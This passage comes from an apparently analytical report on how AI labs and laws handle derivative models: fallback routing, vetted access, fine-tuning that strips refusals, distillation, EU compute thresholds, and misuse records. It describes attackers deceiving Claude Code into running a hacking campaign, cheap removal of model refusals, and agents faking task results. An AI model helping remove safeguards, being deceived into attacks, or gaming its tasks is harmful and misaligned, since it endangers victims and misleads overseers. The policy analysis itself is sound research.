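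The fallback model has also improved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that by August the system was sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 in biology, and so "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". This is plausible, but it only compares the two models, and each new fallback model would need its own evidence.

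The same update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. When Anthropic narrows its classifiers, fewer harmless requests go to the weaker model, but the most dangerous ones still do.

### Access for vetted users

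Anthropic lifts Mythos 5's safeguards by field, so an approved security team gets a version without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones. If an approved user turned out to be malicious, the damage would be more likely to stay within one field.

Vetting is supposed to make up for the missing safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic said it would judge potential partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their planned use was. The 2025 policy required controls that gave "equivalent levels of assurance", such as vetting, monitoring and logging. Anthropic keeps records of all Mythos 5 and Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's service.

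These arrangements support the earlier suggestion that vetted versions are an exception to the claim that derivatives get less oversight, but they will be harder to maintain as the number of users grows. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5 to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced hacking capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well. A similar scheme for life scientists includes Opus and Sonnet models.

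That expansion suggests the cheaper models now have their own restrictions, since otherwise nobody would need to apply. Anthropic seems to have extended some controls to models below its flagship as they became more capable. This weakens the claim that companies guard only their best model, though extending the controls took time and older models may not have the same restrictions.

OpenAI also has a version for vetted defenders, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved specialists, so Axios overstated their freedom in June when it described the company's approach as giving "unrestricted access" only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Anthropic also keeps some blocks in place for its vetted users, but divides them by scientific or technical field.

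Google's restricted cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller model, but specialised training made it more sensitive than its size would suggest. A company that assigned safeguards by size alone would have missed that added sensitivity.

### How larger and smaller models behave

A smaller model can have fewer hosted safeguards and still refuse as often as the flagship. In 2025, Anthropic gave its models tens of thousands of clearly harmful prompts. Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 98.99 per cent of them and Opus 4 to 98.43 per cent. Opus 4 scored lower partly because its greater ability in biology made some of its answers more harmful. Adding the ASL-3 safeguards raised its rate to 98.76 per cent and blocked all of its harmful answers about biology.

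These differences are tiny, and they show that Sonnet 4 was not an unguarded alternative for a casual user whom Opus 4 had refused. Because the prompts were simple, the results don't show how the models would fare against someone determined to bypass their refusals, which is the threat ASL-3 is meant to address.

Tests of how AI agents carry out their own work need more careful interpretation. If a company's older, cheaper model cheated on many more tasks than its newest flagship, the cause could be the flagship's newer training methods rather than a difference in size or safeguards. Comparing two models from the same generation would be more informative.

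Such a test would also measure the agent's own conduct, not its willingness to help a criminal. An agent that fakes the results of a programming task might still refuse to write ransomware, and one that works honestly for its user might help with an attack if asked.

### Customer fine-tuning and open releases

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared which models the main developers let people fine-tune or download.

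| Company | Models customers could fine-tune through a hosted service | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and o4-mini | gpt-oss in two sizes |
| Google | Several Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Gemma family |
| Meta | None listed | Llama 4 Maverick, its flagship |

Anthropic was the most restrictive, offering only an old, small model for fine-tuning. Of the three closed developers, only Google let customers fine-tune its flagship, which the institute took to be Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute recorded safety measures on Anthropic's and Google's fine-tuning services, but such measures can fail, as OpenAI's apparently did in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

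Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 tests if the company released its weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning can probably strip out safeguards easily. In effect, Anthropic couldn't have released Opus 4's weights and still met its own standard. Companies rarely acknowledge so directly in their documents that a flagship's safeguards depend on controlling its derivatives.

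The other three companies now keep their flagships closed and publish the weights of smaller models. OpenAI and Google were already doing this. Meta has since moved to a closed flagship, Muse Spark, and published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from it. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the open models it listed from these companies.

This is the closest the companies come to deliberately releasing the less guarded model to the public. They can defend it by arguing that the open models are weaker, and OpenAI at least tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become before publishing it. That argument works only if the smaller models stay well below dangerous levels of ability. The defence doesn't apply to developers that publish their flagship models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 after a staged release.

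### When a derivative needs a new assessment

Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing of a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully tested. A model met that standard through either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more from a model. A model below the standard needed no further tests unless the official in charge of the policy asked for them. A smaller distilled version, or a light fine-tune made soon after the last full test, would normally have fallen below it.

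This gap was smaller than it seems, because the full tests had to use models without safety training and consider what an attacker could add with fine-tuning and better software. They also had to include a safety margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model or someone stole it. Anthropic was therefore testing the parent in roughly the condition of its worst likely derivative. If Sonnet 4 without safety training falls below the danger level, an ordinary fine-tune of it probably does too. But the policy said the effects of later modification were "very difficult" to estimate, and a specialised derivative could outperform its parent in a dangerous field.

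Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, replaces this with regular reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models and certain internal ones, and it can assess similar models as a group. Between reports, a public release needs its own analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed.

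A smaller version of Fable 5 would therefore appear in the next Risk Report but wouldn't trigger a separate analysis at launch. Releasing the same model with fewer safeguards wouldn't trigger one either, because the trigger is greater capability. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. These commitments may be enough if a company chooses its changes carefully, but outsiders might not learn of a reduction in safeguards until months later.

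The policy has two larger limits. It covers only catastrophic harms, leaving harms like fraud and harassment to Anthropic's ordinary rules of use. It also applies only to Anthropic's own models and actions, so it doesn't cover a rival's model distilled from Claude. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect models on its ASL-2 tier from distillation, reasoning that their abilities weren't yet dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers now look for distillation. When they detect it, the system sends the request to the weaker model, so a persistent distiller can no longer learn from Fable 5 but may still learn something from the fallback.

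### Rivals with weaker safeguards

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It abandoned that approach in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to carry out the strictest measures alone. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

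In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its commitments therefore depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if necessary. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

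These commitments don't apply when Anthropic's rivals have weak safeguards. Anthropic can then justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems already pose the risk. If it does, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

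A laboratory could therefore loosen its flagship's safeguards because less guarded models exist. For chemical and biological weapons, however, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than a less careful rival even if it adjusted its own safeguards.

An Anthropic employee points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On that view, the new version mainly makes an existing escape clause more visible. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken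 their own commitments without adopting measures to compensate.

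## What laws require of modified and distilled models

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, but a law binds every developer it covers. Most laws on advanced AI decide who that is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For many language models, the approximate figure is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and explain why compute suits a regulator. It combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The Commission also calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

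Compute is a worse proxy for the danger of a derivative than for that of a flagship model. Creating a flagship's capabilities takes an enormous amount of computing, but removing its refusals takes very little. A law that applies above a compute threshold will therefore tend to cover the flagship but not the altered copy.

### The two tiers of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a guide, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The model's provider is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, but none of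 these duties requires the model to refuse any requests.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them (including by attacking their safeguards), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

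A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't cite its safeguards, because the European Commission holds that a model with good mitigations still poses the risk they are meant to control. This rule makes sense for derivatives, which may keep the original model's capabilities but lose its safeguards.

But "high-impact" is defined relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the threshold to change as capabilities increase. A model as dangerous as last year's flagship could in time fall below the threshold, even though it could still do everything it did before.

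The Act also exempts providers of open-source models from supplying the technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so publishing a flagship's weights doesn't free its developer from testing it. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model, limit it to research or make large users buy a separate licence.

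A provider can check the identity of people who download the model and still keep the exemption, so it can have some control over who gets the weights without taking on more paperwork. The licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier (a person or firm that changes a model someone else built) takes on a provider's duties. In July 2025, the Commission said that a modifier takes on these duties only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it said a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

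Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A third of 10²⁵ operations is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or nearly 8,000 times as many.

If the modifier knows or can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of that amount. Otherwise, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The first row of the table assumes that the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

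| What the modifier knows about the original | Line in operations | The example as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Its compute, 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/5,000 |
| That it has systemic risk, but not its compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 1/8,000 |
| That it has no systemic risk, but not its compute | 3.3 × 10²² | About 1/80 |

When the number of weights stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, and the rule then depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. In the first row, that threshold is 5 trillion tokens.

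Removing refusals takes far fewer than one billion tokens. In the Safety Gap experiments, training on 1,000 harmless examples accidentally undid most of a model's refusals. If each example were 500 tokens long, one pass through them with a 70-billion-weight model would take 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, a third of 10²⁵, is about 16 million times higher. Someone could therefore publish a copy of a systemic-risk model that refuses nothing and, judged by compute alone, have no duties as its provider.

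The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside the rules and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But the one-third threshold is only indicative. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement of what counts as a significant change.

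Removing a dangerous model's refusals could plausibly count as a significant change in systemic risk, even if it took little computing. The modifier could reply that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which the change did not alter. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### The Commission's reasons for a high line

The Commission wanted to support innovation, and a low threshold would have imposed legal duties on many people who adapt models for harmless purposes. It also reasoned that a modification large enough to reach the threshold would probably use a lot of new data, which the copyright policy and training summary cover. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more operations. It acknowledged that few modifications might currently reach the threshold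 and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

On systemic risk, the European Commission holds that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This suggests that the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes that it can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals. On this reading, a developer that publishes a systemic-risk model must already account for copies with their refusals removed in its risk assessment.

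It is reasonable to have the original developer assess the risks of modified copies. OpenAI could test the most dangerous versions others might make of gpt-oss, which hobbyists could not do for their own copies. But if the original model is below the systemic-risk tier, nobody has a duty to assess what a copy without its safeguards could do.

The rule also assumes that large gains in capability need large amounts of compute. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came entirely from post-training. If another firm made similar gains with less than a third of the original compute, it would not normally count as a provider under the Commission's guide.

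A modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties if the original model had no systemic risk, because the documentation and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

### Distilled and merged models

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. A company therefore can't move its flagship out of the stricter tier by compressing it or fine-tuning a new version. A smaller model that had its own pretraining and then learned from the flagship is harder to classify.

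The tier that applies to Meta's Muse Glimmer could depend on whether it counts as the same model as Muse Spark. If it does, and training Spark took more than 10²⁵ operations, Glimmer would belong in the stricter tier despite its size. If Glimmer counts as a separate model, the guidelines would let Meta leave the compute used to train Spark out of Glimmer's total. A model with 30 billion weights, all active for every token, would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations on its own.

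A rival's distilled model is clearly separate. Its maker doesn't have to count the teacher's training, but does have to count the computing that produced the teacher's answers, unless the answers are publicly available. This usually adds little, because producing a token takes only about two operations per weight. Lambert's highest estimate for the data that Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude was 400 billion tokens. With an invented teacher of one trillion weights, that comes to

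2 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²³ operations

or 8 per cent of the systemic-risk line. This may make no difference to the largest Chinese models, whose own training could easily exceed 10²⁵. It matters more for a small student, which might learn a good deal from a flagship and still count as an ordinary model.

Merging creates the opposite problem, because the guidelines add up the compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model. Averaging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would produce one with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk line, although the averaging itself takes almost no computing. The guidelines don't explain how this fits with the one-third rule. The Act might not apply to a hobbyist who gave the merged model away, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

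### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require providers to recall them and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

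Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are sensible questions, but they concern the makers of closed flagships. The newsletter also describes an open letter's objection that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, have until August 2027 to comply.

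The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left the basic duties for general-purpose models and the limit on the open-source exemption unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the scope of these rules to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the Commission's guidelines.

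The amendment also prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A ban suits derivatives much better than counting operations, because such a tool is unlawful however little computing went into it. It is less clear how a ban on AI systems applies to an adapter file that does nothing until someone loads it into an image model.

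The 10²⁵ threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was postponed. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising it would let officials concentrate on fewer models, but it would also release some open-weight models from the stricter tier and raise the fallback threshold for people who modify the rest.

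### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had explicit rules for derivatives. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor such derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

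Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. Critics make a similar argument about derivatives, but the vetoed bill did more to address derivatives than any American law since.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

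SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning or other modifications. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later used 2 × 10²⁵ more for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold.

This rule stops a company from staying under the threshold by training in stages, but it doesn't cover the typical downstream modifier. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. A hobbyist who removes a flagship model's refusals with a few dollars' worth of computing doesn't meet that definition. The law has no separate provision for distilled models. A student model with 70 billion weights would need about 240 trillion tokens to qualify through its own training.

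SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage. It does not cover scams and fake nudes, for which small derivatives are already good enough.

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million. The law would therefore have covered a distilled model that cost far less than $100 million, but not one that cost $4 million.

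Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with wording based on SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027. The original distillation clause is therefore not a reliable guide to what New York will enforce, though it is a useful model for other lawmakers.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the original bill also set a narrower standard for harm than SB 53, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could have argued that harm caused by a stranger using an altered copy of its model did not meet that standard.

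### The federal position

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded it. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the rescission left voluntary guidance but no enforceable federal framework for developing or deploying open-weight models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order can't repeal them.

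The main federal actions since then have dealt with particular companies or practices. The order to suspend Fable 5 applied to a closed flagship model, and September's advisory concerned distillation by Chinese companies. Neither set safeguard requirements for people who fine-tune open-weight models in the United States.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses one harm that derivatives often cause. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not regulate the models used to make the images.

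### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

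These controls could have a large effect on derivatives even if they never mention fine-tuning. Many modified models descend from Chinese families, so delaying the publication of one Chinese flagship would also delay its modified copies everywhere. A licence also applies before publication, the only time when a government can still keep the weights from spreading. But an easier path for open-source releases may mean little scrutiny of the models that are easiest to modify, and a licensing office concerned with China's technological position might not check whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Under the exemption, Qwen and GLM models that are already public stay publicly available.

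China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI can apply to people who modify models, because they cover anyone who uses the technology to offer a service to the public in mainland China. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and puts it in a public chatbot is therefore responsible for the service, however little compute it used. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. The measures don't cover someone who runs an altered copy privately.

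### Making hosts responsible

Under the EU guidelines, the provider of a model in a public repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the repository. Some of the provider's duties could move to the host, so that regulators would deal with a handful of large sites instead of thousands of uploaders, many of them anonymous. The law could require hosts to verify who downloads certain models, remove copies altered for criminal use, or keep records that help investigators.

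However, takedowns have proved easy to get around. A host that faced fines for missing a dangerous model would probably remove many harmless ones, including models that security researchers need. Small hosts couldn't afford to test what people upload.

A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. If a regulator had already found a particular model dangerous without its refusals, hosts could put all its derivatives behind identity checks without guessing each publisher's intentions. The case for such a duty is even stronger for tools that run on the host's own computers, such as Hugging Face's image-editing Spaces.

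### Making original developers responsible

SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over foreseeable derivatives, and the Commission's reasoning supports the same approach. Original developers are few and usually well funded, and they make the choices that matter most, such as whether to filter the training data and whether to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues point to the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" as a way to judge whether a release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that links specific claims about a system's safety to evidence.

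One objection to this duty is that developers would be answerable for things they can't observe or stop. Licence terms give them little control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A law requiring safeguards that no one could remove would amount to a ban on open weights, since Hossain and colleagues defeated the safeguards of every model they tested. The duty would be more reasonable if it depended on whether a copy without safeguards would be dangerous, rather than on whether someone could make one.

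Distillation needs different treatment. If a rival uses fake accounts to copy a company's flagship model, the company is a victim, and holding it responsible for the student model's missing safeguards would be unfair. The company could fairly be required to look for large-scale distillation, but whoever trained the student model should be responsible for it.

### Replacing compute with capability tests

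Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies assign each system to one of three access tiers. These bodies would assess the system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and apply the highest tier that any of these indicated. Compute could raise a system's tier but never lower it. A small model specialised in biology could therefore face stricter controls than a much larger general assistant.

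Under European law, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power is probably the best existing tool against a small but dangerous derivative, although the Commission would first have to learn that the derivative existed.

Testing a model is harder than estimating its compute. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose, though it may use benchmarks in future. Results can also depend heavily on the setup, as Japan's retest of GLM-5.3 showed, so a developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have an incentive to choose a setup that lowers its model's scores. No public body could test every variant on Hugging Face.

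Toh and Jain want small teaching models to be as open as possible, but their scheme would give a system whose safeguards are removable the narrowest access in its tier, or move it up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. Almost every open-weight model has removable safeguards, so the scheme, applied literally, would restrict models whose derivatives can do very little harm.

Testing each original model once, after experts had removed its safeguards and retrained it, would avoid much of the need to test its many derivatives separately. Regulators could apply the result to the whole family and leave ordinary fine-tunes alone. They would need to test again when someone added a dangerous new skill or when training methods improved, but the modifiers most likely to make retesting necessary are also the least likely to report their changes.

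## Records of actual misuse and of users turned away

People who alter a model to commit crimes don't announce it, so the records of real misuse are patchy. These advertisements, forum posts, warnings from security agencies, and reports that AI companies publish about their own users are still the only direct evidence on whether safeguards displace misuse to less-governed derivatives. Most show which model a person used, but few show what that person had tried first.

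### Services built on models without safeguards

Lin and colleagues, who mapped models without safeguards on Hugging Face, also traced businesses that use them. They started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to generate text. They searched settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic for the underlying models. They identified models for 65 of the applications, and 52 of those used at least one open-weight model without safeguards.

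Of the 52 services, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 offered general uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered erotic stories, with some overlap. Lin and colleagues count the erotic services as cybercrime, which is too broad because much of that material is legal for adults, though some clearly isn't. One role-play service reportedly carried prompts involving child sexual abuse, and after it began removing them, some users looked for ways around its rules.

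Many of these customers probably wanted something that mainstream chatbots refuse to write. But 71 per cent of the services also offered closed models, or open-weight ones with their safeguards intact. The role-play service with the abuse prompts had more than 14,000 active users and charged subscribers $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Its more expensive subscriptions included more powerful models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The operator could hardly have charged extra for GPT-4o if customers had cared only about avoiding refusals.

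The evidence from criminal forums is more limited. Among 16,106 listings on three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 that involved models without safeguards. They searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed any seller who kept the model's name secret. Twenty listings promoted services, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. This is a kind of displacement, but the users were moving to a free substitute from an expensive criminal service rather than from a flagship model.

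WormGPT's operators claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model that had no safeguards to remove. They could have built it even if nobody had ever altered a model to stop it refusing requests.

Lin and colleagues also found 229 free applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models without safeguards. They judged only 14 of these to be designed for malicious services, all of them for erotic role-play or stories. Most of the rest were ordinary tools for running a model on one's own computer. People who use such models may therefore not want harmful answers, let alone be criminals whom a safeguarded model turned away.

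### Extremists and scammers

The records of extremist use are mostly anecdotes. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups, found the post. The post is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that the AI's answer was correct, that a flagship model had refused the question, or that the person went any further.

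Another of NPR's examples comes closer to displacement. A user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. The suggestion to switch came after the safeguard, as the displacement claim requires. But this is a single exchange, found by the AI security company Alice, and it doesn't show whether the first user took the advice.

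Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries more about the tone of such answers than the information in them. In demonstrations, some altered models responded to a bomb plot with cheerful encouragement, and Hunter fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Capability tests don't measure that risk, and even a small model could pose it. NPR also notes that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots that had their safeguards on, so they don't always need to switch to an altered model.

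### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In the best-documented case of AI-assisted hacking, the attackers used a flagship developer's own safeguarded service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

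The human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses in them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

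A state-backed group could have run a large open-weight model on its own hardware. Its use of Claude suggests that it considered a better model worth the risk of getting caught. The UK AI Security Institute estimated around then that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed models in hacking, so switching to one would have meant a real loss of ability.

The choice also allowed Anthropic to act against the attackers. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. No AI company could have done any of this if the group had used a model on its own computers.

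However, the case is weak evidence of how attackers respond to stricter safeguards. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but even Opus 4.6, released months later, had no hosted safeguards that blocked hacking requests. The group had found a way past the refusals, so it had no need to leave Claude. The case doesn't show whether the group would have persisted against Fable 5's classifiers or moved to GLM-5.3.

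### Lambert's objection

The release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026 offered a rough test, since the model had nearly matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. Within days, developers also published copies that no longer refused requests, according to Blanco's (2026) summary of Anthropic's findings in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. Anyone waiting for such a model could therefore get one by September.

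On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued in "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends, not by causing a sudden jump. According to Blanco, he also said that public information suggests closed models, not open ones, caused most existing AI-assisted attacks. He admitted that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

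His argument works well against predictions of disaster but poorly against predictions of less visible misuse. If people had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or payment systems, everyone would have noticed, even if nobody could say which model they had used. The lack of any such disaster is decent evidence against the most alarming short-term forecasts. But if ordinary criminals had switched from Claude to GLM-5.3 for the kinds of attack they were already making, the public might not have noticed.

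A month is also a short time. Attackers have to find a use for a new model, and victims can take months to discover a breach and longer to disclose it.

Later that October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security incident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that the word "fine" might understate the expensive period of adjustment ahead. He still thought finding a flaw was only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using the Firefox flaws that researchers had exploited with GLM-5.3 would also have to get people to visit a malicious website.

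Black October is not conclusive evidence of misuse, because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack and defenders also use AI to find flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in their exploitation. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

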